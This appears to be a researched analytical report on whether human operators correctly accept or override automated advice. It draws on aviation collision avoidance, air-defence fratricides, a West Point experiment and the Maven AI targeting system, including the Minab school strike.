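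This is a good reason to broaden the experiments. When automation acts on false data, the operator has to recognise the error and stop the automation, as well as take over as they would if an autopilot disconnected. Even so, a wider definition doesn't cover the nuclear study. The faulty data on Qantas 72 made the flight control computers act wrongly, but by Wickens and colleagues' account, the procedure system did nothing wrong when the valve stuck.

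The article drew many responses. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues proposed a complementary classification based on an older distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour. Mumaw took a more practical view in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024). He thinks the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how an interface shows what the automation is doing and whether it has failed or is working as designed. Mumaw's approach is more useful for overriding, because a pilot in a sudden dive needs to know what is moving the controls before classifying the fault.

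New experiments described in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) may help answer this question. They use a compact simulator laboratory to test operators one at a time on systemic failures, such as automatic systems that work against each other, to find out how these failures affect performance and what might help operators handle them.

### Who releases the weapon

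Most of this research is about advice, but *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) examined the last step by varying whether the pilot or the computer fired a weapon.

Twelve pilots, with just under 100 to 5,500 flying hours, flew a single-seat simulator. They had to follow a path drawn on the display, correct any of five lights and four gauges that went out of range, and attack ground targets. The targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, and each shape required a particular weapon. Pilots did the targeting in one of three ways.

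- In the manual version, the pilot found and identified the target, chose the weapon and fired it.
- In the partly automatic version, the computer found the target and chose the weapon, but the pilot checked both and controlled the release.
- In the fully automatic version, the computer did everything, including firing.

Pilots followed the path most accurately when targeting was fully automatic, less accurately when it was automatic but they controlled the release, and least accurately when they did all the targeting themselves. However, they responded to the lights and gauges faster when they controlled the release (3.28 seconds on average) than when the computer fired (3.81 seconds).

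Hancock's explanation for the slower responses is that a pilot responsible for a computer that may fire at any moment has to keep watching it. If nothing can fire without the pilot's consent, the pilot can safely look away for a moment. Management by consent might therefore take less attention than supervising an automatic weapon, even though the pilot also has to give consent. Hancock didn't track the pilots' eye movements, so this is only a possible explanation.

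He concludes that pilots should keep control of the release. There are good reasons for this, but his data don't clearly favour it, because pilots flew the path more accurately when the computer fired. The experiment can't settle whether a half-second gain in responding to a warning light is worth more than a small improvement in flying, which is a matter of judgment. Both differences between the automatic versions only just reached statistical significance.

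In each automated trial, Hancock had the computer choose the wrong weapon for the last target. After the fully automatic trial, he asked how many targets the system had correctly destroyed, and all but one answer accounted for the error. However, the pilots knew the question was coming, and they had to watch only six targets in six minutes, with shapes that were easy to tell apart. A crew watching real radar tracks for hours, with no reason to expect an error, would probably do worse. Hancock also did not measure whether a pilot could have stopped the wrong weapon, as he recorded only what the pilots reported afterwards.

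### Choosing a way around traffic

*The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness* (Dao, Brandt and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center that varied how much choice pilots had in avoiding other aircraft. Seventeen airline pilots took part, but the analysis left out five who had difficulty learning the tools. In the automated version, the computer proposed a new route and the pilot had to carry it out unchanged. In the interactive version, the pilot could modify the proposal first. In the manual version, the pilot drew the new route without a proposal.

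After each encounter, the pilots answered questions such as what their heading had been at the start or how much later they would now reach the next waypoint. They could still see the frozen display, so a quick answer suggested that they already knew the information or where to find it.

| Version | Correct answers | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | 73% | 27.2 seconds |
| Interactive | 69% | 19.6 seconds |
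| Manual | 72% | 18.2 seconds |

Accuracy didn't differ significantly, but pilots took much longer to answer after the automated version. Dao and colleagues take the slower answers as a sign of poorer awareness. They had expected the added work of the manual version to reduce awareness too, but it didn't.

In the interactive version, the computer also selected an action, yet the pilots answered almost as quickly as when they planned the route themselves. A recommendation may therefore do little damage to awareness as long as the operator has a real opportunity to change it. If so, the claimed boundary between analysis and selection matters less than the point at which the operator stops making choices.

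One weakness is that every pilot did the automated version first. Dao and colleagues checked for a practice effect by comparing the first and second halves of that block, and found no improvement. But the pilots then trained on the route-drawing tool before trying the other two versions, which could have helped them read the display faster. The comparison between the interactive and manual versions is more reliable, because half the pilots did them in each order.

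### From awareness to an actual override

Slower answers don't necessarily mean that pilots would miss an error. The automation in the NASA study never failed, and the researchers told pilots that its conflict detection was 100% reliable. Pilots in the automated version also had no authority to refuse a route. Dao and colleagues used that restriction to study awareness, so they didn't learn how often pilots would have wanted to refuse a route, or whether they would have done so if allowed.

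For the same reason, the recovery figures in the meta-analysis don't describe a pilot struggling against MCAS. They measure how well people take over after the automation has stopped. The experiments with wrong advice are closer to the pilot's situation because the person has to reject the machine's output, but the machine then does nothing until the person acts.

None of these experiments tested how an operator's authority or the length of the veto window affects the chance of stopping an automatic action. The research gives some reason to think that people get worse at catching errors once a machine recommends the response, but it doesn't show how often they could still act in time if the machine also carried it out.

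## When operators override, or decline to, are they right?

An override can save an aircraft or destroy one. To judge an operator's decision, you need to know whether the system's advice was right and whether the operator followed it. These two factors give four possible outcomes.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The operator accepts it | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance |
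| The operator rejects it | Wrong rejection | Correct rejection |

"Advice" here includes instructions, recommended options and labels on radar tracks. It also includes silence, which operators normally take to mean that nothing is wrong. Omission and commission errors are therefore both wrong acceptances of advice.

A pilot who ignores a correct instruction to climb may still pass well clear of the other aircraft, and a missile crew may shoot down an ally by following advice that any sensible crew would have followed. It helps to classify a decision by whether the advice was right, and to ask separately what the operator could have known.

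### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) from the BFU, the German accident investigation bureau.

A Swiss controller was responsible for the two aircraft, which were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet, and his conflict alert was out of service. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that the main telephone line was also down, and that he was trying to reach another airport on the reserve line until two minutes before the accident. By AIN's account, he should have acted at least 90 seconds before the collision, but he gave his first instruction with 44 seconds left.

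The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend. About seven seconds later, TCAS issued them an advisory to climb and issued the 757 crew an advisory to descend. Someone in the Tupolev's cockpit pointed out the climb advisory. Another crew member replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The 757 crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft descended and collided at 34,890 feet.

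The 757 crew correctly accepted their TCAS advisory, and the Tupolev crew wrongly rejected theirs. The 757 crew died anyway, because their descent could work only if the other aircraft didn't also descend. The advisories came about 36 seconds before the collision. In that time, an aircraft making the standard response descends about 740 feet, more than the 600-foot vertical separation target at that altitude. The Tupolev crew could therefore have ignored TCAS and survived, as long as they stayed level.

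It is harder to call them unreasonable. The controller's instruction was sensible when he gave it, and it became dangerous only when TCAS, without his knowledge, sent the 757 the same way. The rules also didn't clearly settle which instruction took priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the BFU found international regulations on responding to advisories ambiguous, and that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

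*AIRHILT* (2025), a paper on detecting conflicts between aircraft, states the rule that is now accepted, that a TCAS advisory must always take precedence over a controller's clearance. This makes sense even though controllers often have information that TCAS lacks. TCAS gives the two crews matching instructions almost at once, while a controller has to speak to them one at a time, using a radar picture that may be several seconds old. But EUROCONTROL's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study* (2017) lists other events in which crews followed the controller instead.

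### How often pilots follow an advisory

EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, has also measured what pilots do in ordinary flights. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used 12 months of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. Transponders report each advisory to the ground, so the researchers could start from the advisories instead of from accidents.

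Of 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, 144 could not be assessed because the radio message left out the vertical speed the pilot had to avoid. The other 1,032 were assessed by the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. By the standard industry method, pilots followed 38% of these advisories, responded too weakly to 24% and responded too strongly to 5%. In 34% of cases, they seemed to be going the opposite way.

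The international federations of pilots and controllers publicised the 38% and 34% figures in a warning to their members, IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*. Much of the alarming second figure comes from the method. Most advisories tell a pilot to level off. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when it gets one. A pilot who takes the standard five seconds to react, then applies a quarter g, has three seconds to slow the climb before the check. That takes off about 1,450 feet a minute, so the aircraft is still climbing at 650. The method can record this as an opposite response even though the pilot has done exactly what TCAS assumes.

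Michalski and Drozdowski therefore tried a second method, which counts a change of speed in the right direction as following the advisory. By this measure, pilots followed 492 of 894 advisories, or 55%, and went the opposite way in only nine. This method covers fewer of the level-off advisories, but including the rest barely changes the 55% figure. The results depend heavily on what the advisory asked for.

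| Response after eight seconds | Told to climb or descend | Told to level off |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 85 (31%) | 407 (65%) |
| Right direction but too weak | 104 (39%) | 177 (28%) |
| No response | 63 (23%) | 14 (2%) |
| Opposite | 9 (3%) | 0 |
| Stronger than required | 9 (3%) | 26 (4%) |
| Total | 270 | 624 |

A pilot who responds weakly has accepted the advice and is carrying it out slowly. Only the pilots who did nothing or went the opposite way could have rejected it. They make up about 10% of the total, close to an earlier European estimate of 11%, but 27% when the advisory required a climb or descent. Pilots in level flight were the least likely to respond. Of the 38 told to climb or descend, 24 had not responded after eight seconds.

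Some crews that declined an advisory may have had good reasons. In the United States, a crew may decline one if it can see the other aircraft and is sure of staying clear, or if it thinks complying would be dangerous. Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance at high altitude too, where other traffic is harder to see. This counts against what many people in aviation assume, that most refusals happen because the crew can see the other aircraft. They did not study the pilots' reasons.

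In a small number of close encounters, the aircraft passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. Among crews told to climb or descend, the seven that complied passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of about 460 feet. The 26 that did nothing averaged about 280 feet, and the two that went the wrong way averaged about 100. One crew that did nothing had only 24 feet of vertical separation, although the other aircraft may have been well off to the side. These samples are too small to measure the risk, but they suggest that at least some of the refusals were wrong.

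Older American figures look worse. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) cites a study in which 64% of responses were in the right direction but too slow or too gentle, and 23% were in the opposite direction, so at most 13% matched TCAS's assumptions. The paper calls the 23% shocking but notes that some of these pilots may have been flying by sight. The figure may also depend on how an opposite response was defined, since a change of definition in the European data cut opposite responses from 34% to 1%.

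Neither set of figures shows how many refusals were wrong. A level-off advisory often goes to a crew that was about to level off anyway, so ignoring it may do no harm. But the pilot can't count on that, because the other aircraft's crew may make a mistake.

### What Aegis displayed on the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the case as an example of algorithm aversion. It says that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

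The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports a weaker claim. Aegis measured the aircraft's position, height and speed and received its transponder code. The recordings are consistent with an airliner, as they show the aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and sending a type of code used by both civilian and military aircraft. But the radar couldn't identify the type of aircraft, so the crew had to decide what it was.

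The crew made two serious errors. One operator reported a second code, of a type that only military aircraft use, and the crew connected it with Iranian F-14 fighters. The recordings contain no such code from Flight 655. Investigators thought the operator had probably left his equipment set to the airport's range, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Others then wrongly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

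In the second error, the crew acted on a wrong altitude although Aegis had the right one. They misread it or relied on someone who had. The inquiry does not describe anyone reading the correct altitude and rejecting it. Misreading was easy because the large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude. An operator had to read it as a number on a small display, then compare it with later numbers to tell a climb from a descent. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended putting altitude on the large screens, a remedy for misreading but not for a crew's distrust of its equipment.

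The captain did reject one piece of correct advice, but it came from a person in the control room, who suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. He acknowledged this before deciding to fire. He was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than four minutes to decide after first hearing of a possible threat. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

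### Patriot in 2003 and the USS Gettysburg in 2024

The loss of a British Tornado and its two airmen on 23 March 2003 is a much clearer case. The Patriot crew wrongly accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The British board of inquiry found that the Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder was probably not working and that Patriot's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad. It also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

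The crew could therefore have avoided the error by waiting, but they believed a missile was heading for their own radar. If they had been right, waiting might have killed them. The board noted that their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of on recognising false alarms.

The shooting down of a US Navy F-18 ten days later is harder to classify. Keeping the launchers on standby had been a correct override made in advance, but an order to ready them accidentally undid it and set off an automatic launch against a false track. Nobody decided to accept the false track and fire. The only later decision was whether to abort the missile, and Hawley and the Army board judge that decision differently.

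In a third incident, on 24 March, the warning equipment on a US F-16 showed that a radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The warning was correct, but the pilot wrongly concluded that the radar was hostile.

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. A second missile narrowly missed another F/A-18. The ship had been defending against Houthi attacks, and its crew mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

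The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. He had poor situation awareness, and the team in the ship's combat information centre did not help him recover it. The investigation also described problems with the equipment meant to identify the jets as friendly. The captain accepted a wrong identification, but people on board had produced much of it, so blaming either automation bias or algorithm aversion would be too simple. As on the Vincennes, correct information existed but did not inform the decision.

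### Why accidents can't give an error rate

These cases are all failures, and the error rate depends on what they are compared with. In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance in Iraq, the US Defense Science Board found that the system had engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable one. Adding the Tornado and the F-18 gives 11 engagements, two of which (18%) killed friendly aircrew. But coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties during the war, and Patriot crews must have tracked friendly aircraft thousands of times without firing, so two errors are a very small share of those encounters.

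Both calculations are correct, but neither measures how well crews judged the system's advice. Measuring that requires knowing how often Patriot mislabelled a friendly aircraft and the crew caught the mistake. These cases are hard to count because no aircraft is shot down and there is often no report.

An invented example shows how misleading the missing cases can be. Suppose a system gives 10,000 pieces of advice, 200 of them wrong. Operators reject 150 of the wrong ones and 100 of the right ones. One mistake in ten causes an accident.

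| Outcome | Number | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 9,700 | 0 |
| Wrong acceptance | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong rejection | 100 | 10 |
| Correct rejection | 150 | 0 |

Operators who overrode the system were right 60% of the time. If they had accepted everything, there would have been 20 accidents instead of 15. But an investigator who saw only the accidents would find that two-thirds of them followed an override, and might well recommend forbidding overrides.

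Now suppose that only 100 pieces of advice were wrong and operators caught 75 of them. They would have 12 or 13 accidents, again mostly after overrides, but this time forbidding overrides would reduce the number to 10. The accident files would look nearly the same in both cases, even though the right policy is different.

Successful overrides usually enter the record only because something else went wrong. The Qantas captain correctly ignored his faulty instruments, but investigators learned this because the aircraft then injured more than a hundred people. The successful use of the cutout switches on the flight before the Lion Air crash became widely known only after the next crew died.

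Correct acceptances are even less likely to be documented, because nobody investigates a flight on which the system was right and the pilot did as instructed. The European radar study comes closest to solving this problem for aviation, since it starts from every recorded advisory. But sorting the cases into all four outcomes would also require the pilots' reasons and an estimate of what would have happened if they had responded differently. Outsiders have no comparable count for air-defence crews, whose logs are usually secret.

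### A test with 236 cadets

In an experiment, researchers decide which advice is wrong, so they can count every outcome. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran such an experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 they had invited.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with the 702 participants in an earlier experiment who had attended university and were no older than 25. Horowitz and Kahn ran that experiment in 2022 and published it in 2024. It covered 9,000 adults in nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. According to Kahn and colleagues, it found that automation bias varied with people's background in AI in a way that resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident.

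Both groups looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with no time limit, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with parts of the picture obscured.

In most rounds they then got advice and could change their answer, though one of the nine conditions had no advice. The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst, and was described either as having had "extensive testing and training" (which Kahn and colleagues call high confidence) or as still being tested and trained (low confidence). Whether the advice was right was random.

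| Advice | Cadets changed their answer | Civilians changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Low confidence | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| From an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| From a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

The cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the source had been well tested, while testing made little difference to the civilians. Neither group cared much whether the advice came from an AI or a person. The paper's summary statistics give higher overall switching rates, 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, without explaining the difference. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it couldn't help here because the well-tested source was no more likely to be right.

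Kahn and colleagues then counted mistakes in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves. They looked only at advice from the AI.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong acceptance | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Wrong rejection | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone than the civilians to automation bias but no less prone to algorithm aversion. The percentages are shares of all decisions, whether the advice was right or wrong, but a participant can wrongly accept advice only when it is wrong. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that cadets accepted wrong advice 8.3% of the time they received it, and civilians 18.2%.

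The figures for wrong rejection are doubtful. The paper describes the count as covering only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the totals are about what you would expect if it covered every easy round with AI advice. Four of the nine conditions used an AI, so 236 cadets with five easy rounds each should have made about 524 decisions with AI advice, and the table has 516.

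If about half of that advice was right, the 229 wrong rejections would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90% of the correct advice. This is hard to believe, because they identified 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds and correct advice would usually have matched their own answer. The count probably includes cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the advice agreed with it. In that case, the 44% and 45% are not rates of algorithm aversion, and the similarity between them means little.

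The result for wrong acceptance is more secure, because wrong acceptance requires someone to abandon a right answer for a wrong one. If the cadets were right more often at first, as they were in practice, they had more opportunities to make this mistake, yet they made it less often.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The civilians got only 52% right in practice, and guessing between the two possible answers would get 50%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so the civilians may have switched more because they rightly doubted themselves rather than because they trusted the AI too much.

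The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. But a score from five rounds is a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably removed only part of the effect of skill. The same analysis found no link between a person's background in AI and wrong acceptance, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. The cadets were also about as reluctant to follow a human analyst as to follow the AI, so the explanation may have little to do with AI.

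The three-year gap between the surveys is another problem. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task doesn't depend on technological knowledge and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is fair, but the second is less helpful because the cadets are not average people and they answered after AI chatbots had become common. A better comparison would survey young civilians now, after giving them enough practice to identify aircraft as well as the cadets did. It would also include only Americans, since the group compared with the cadets came from nine countries.

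Even with a fairer comparison, this task would differ from a missile crew's. The participants always committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot crew sees the system's label along with the track and so may never form an independent view. The experiment also couldn't test omission errors, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

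## What is human approval worth when AI proposes targets in bulk?

Unlike the West Point cadets, staff who approve targets on a modern planning system usually see the software's label before they form their own view, and they have many more targets waiting for review. Governments defend these systems by saying that a person approves every strike. The protection this provides depends on how long the person has for each target and whether they can see anything other than the data that produced the suggestion.

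### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts find objects in drone footage, because its cameras recorded far more than anyone could watch. For comparison, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from Maxar's commercial satellites. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place.

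The name "Maven" now refers to both Project Maven and the Maven Smart System. Project Maven is the whole programme, including the algorithms that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the software platform that staff use to view those detections alongside other intelligence and plan strikes. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

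The platform automates parts of all four stages, but to very different degrees.

| Step | Stage | What the software does | What is left to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feeds | Acquisition | Puts drone, satellite, radar and other data on one map | Opening the original source |
| Detection | Acquisition and analysis | Draws a yellow box around a possible target and labels it | Accepting or rejecting the label |
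| Nomination | Analysis and selection | Cross-references databases, then lists and ranks possible targets | Choosing which ones go forward |
| Pairing with weapons | Selection | Ranks available units by time to strike, distance and fuel | Choosing a unit |
| Approval | Selection | Nothing, under Pentagon policy | Deciding whether to strike |
| Strike | Implementation | Passes on the order | Flying the aircraft or launching the missile |
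| Damage assessment | Acquisition and analysis | Reviews the results and can produce a new target list | Judging whether the strike worked |

Before the Maven Smart System, staff did this work on eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand. Maven puts everything on one screen, which is convenient but also makes it easier to go from a yellow box to an order without consulting anything else.

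People other than the approver are also involved. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) relays journalist Shashank Joshi's description of the targeting process. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools. A specialist matches targets with weapons, a lawyer advises on the consequences, planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders.

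The lawyer, the weapons specialist and the planners all work from the database that the intelligence staff built, so their reviews are not independent. If the database lists a school as a barracks, all three may miss the error for the same reason, just as two sensors blocked by the same ice can outvote a good one. If three reviewers each missed 20% of errors independently, fewer than 1% would get past all three, but more could get through when the reviewers share a faulty source.

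### What the language models do

Large language models were a late addition to Maven. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. According to CSIS, such models let users question the system in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and help develop courses of action like those in the Air Force tests.

Accounts differ on whether Claude suggested targets in the 2026 war against Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 on the first day. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that coordinates other modules and does not recommend targets directly. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries,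 and rank them by importance.

These accounts may describe the same thing. If an officer asks Claude for the most important radar sites and it returns a list that other modules compiled, one observer could say that Claude suggested the targets and another that it only fetched them. The difference matters in practice to the person approving the targets, because errors in the database, the image recognition and the model's summary would each need a different check.

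The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, adds that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal. If so, software is also involved in a step that looked like a human check on the rest of the process.

The model is changing too. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by ordering its suppliers to remove Claude. Crews and staff who have learned where one model tends to fail will have to learn where its replacement does.

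### Processed, nominated and struck

The most quoted throughput figure comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it used language models and 5,000 with them. Her book also quotes an unnamed official who credits language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed. Neither figure comes from a published test, and both may come from the same estimate.

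A processed target may be a detection that an analyst dismisses at once, while a nominated target is one that staff have put forward for attack. The public figures for the Iran campaign cover only targets struck, not those processed or nominated. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. After three weeks the pace was 300 to 500 a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Newsmax. Klare cites a White House total of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 342 a day.

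The table below illustrates what such numbers could mean for review, assuming that every target gets one review, reviews are spread evenly over 24 hours, and reviewers do nothing else.

| Count | Targets a day | Time for each, one reviewer | Time for each, 20 reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processed, with language models | 5,000 | 17 seconds | just under 6 minutes |
| Struck, first day in Iran | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
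| Struck, 38-day average | 342 | 4 minutes | 84 minutes |

Keeping 20 reviewers on duty around the clock takes about 60 people working eight-hour shifts. If there are only 20 people in total, the review time for each of the 5,000 targets falls to less than two minutes.

Suppose the software's precision is 90%, so 500 of the 5,000 targets are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the wrong ones, 100 go forward each day, but if haste cuts their catch rate to 40%, 300 do. A figure of "90% accurate" is therefore little help in estimating how many wrong targets get through unless you also know how well people review them.

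Some of the first day's strikes could have been reviewed before the war, because armies spend months or years beforehand preparing lists of fixed targets, such as bases and bunkers. Staff could have spent hours checking each target, but they may not have. Officials told Bloomberg that before the Iran campaign, Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

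Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first and later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the software had flagged each target. This is one man's account, and the suggestions he accepted may have been good, but he couldn't tell from the screen whether they were.

### How accurate is the recognition?

The best-known public figures come from Manson, who reported for Bloomberg in early 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven's algorithms. In snow, the algorithms' accuracy fell below 30%. Those tests predate the language models and at least two years of further training on new images, so they are weak evidence of how well Maven performs today. But they show that accuracy in one kind of weather can be far below the average.

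Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for the current version. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran.

Even if the algorithms identified every object correctly, an approver would still have to judge the people involved and their purposes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. While most of the surveillance was trained on his compound, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home.

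The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the software correctly recognized a vehicle and did better than the people at the acquisition stage. The mistake would have been in deciding what the vehicle's presence meant, which the commander had to do quickly, during a raid, just after the vehicle appeared.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The attack killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 adults.

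The building had once belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as one. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and painted walls by 2018. In 2019 a US analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. Others reviewed the building in later years and did not correct the entry.

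Officials have given different accounts of AI's part in the strike. In March, some told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported a similar view from its own sources. Later in the year, officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI had contributed, along with bad intelligence, old imagery and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. None of those staff had reviewed the site.

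The two accounts can be reconciled. The false entry was years old and made entirely by humans, and the later account adds a reason why nobody caught it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, some CENTCOM personnel expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. When it raised no flag, they apparently assumed the intelligence was sound, which would be an omission error.

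Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that nothing shows its software was at fault. It may well be right, since there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. But its position means that Palantir and some of the users disagreed about who was checking the data. After the strike, Palantir added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg they had already found some anomalies.

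More review time alone would not have been enough. Semafor points out that reviewers with the outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Rereading the same entry for an hour would have taught them nothing new. A reviewer who compared a recent satellite image with an old one could have seen the playground, possibly within minutes. Time matters because it allows this comparison, which reviewers are less likely to make under pressure to finish the list.

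It is also unclear whether the strike would have happened without AI. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after officials mistook it for a Yugoslav military office. Staff worked more slowly then but still missed the error, and the databases meant to prevent such a strike listed the embassy at its old address. Defense One argues that in Minab targets were selected too quickly to be verified. The published facts fit that explanation, but they fit an outdated database and an ordinary lapse almost as well. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the fair point that no available reporting shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

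Most of the detail comes from unnamed officials speaking to one news organisation, so the many articles repeating it don't independently confirm it. The Decoder relays a separate Los Angeles Times account of the analyst's missed note. The full report could settle much of this, but in October 2026 Bloomberg's sources said the Pentagon planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections. Officially, the investigation was still under way.

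A UN-backed fact-finding mission separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding isn't binding, and the White House dismissed it. The finding concerns legal responsibility for the strike, which doesn't depend on whether a person or a program first put the building on the target list.

The strike also prompted questions in Congress. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The warning is reasonable, and Minab is an obvious example. However, there is still no figure for how often approvers reject a wrong target compared with how often they let one through, and testimony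 can't supply it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike can't show whether AI makes targeting better or worse overall, so Shabibi tried to find out by analyzing a whole campaign. He published the analysis in November 2026 with the monitoring group Airwars, and with The Intercept under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

Somalia is a useful case because Maven arrived there early and at a known time. According to Manson's book, the military introduced Maven's algorithms at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, after training them on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. The number of US strikes the algorithms aided is still classified, so Shabibi's analysis relies on timing. Shabibi reports that civilian harm rose after Maven's introduction and finds no evidence for its advocates' claim that it made targeting more accurate.

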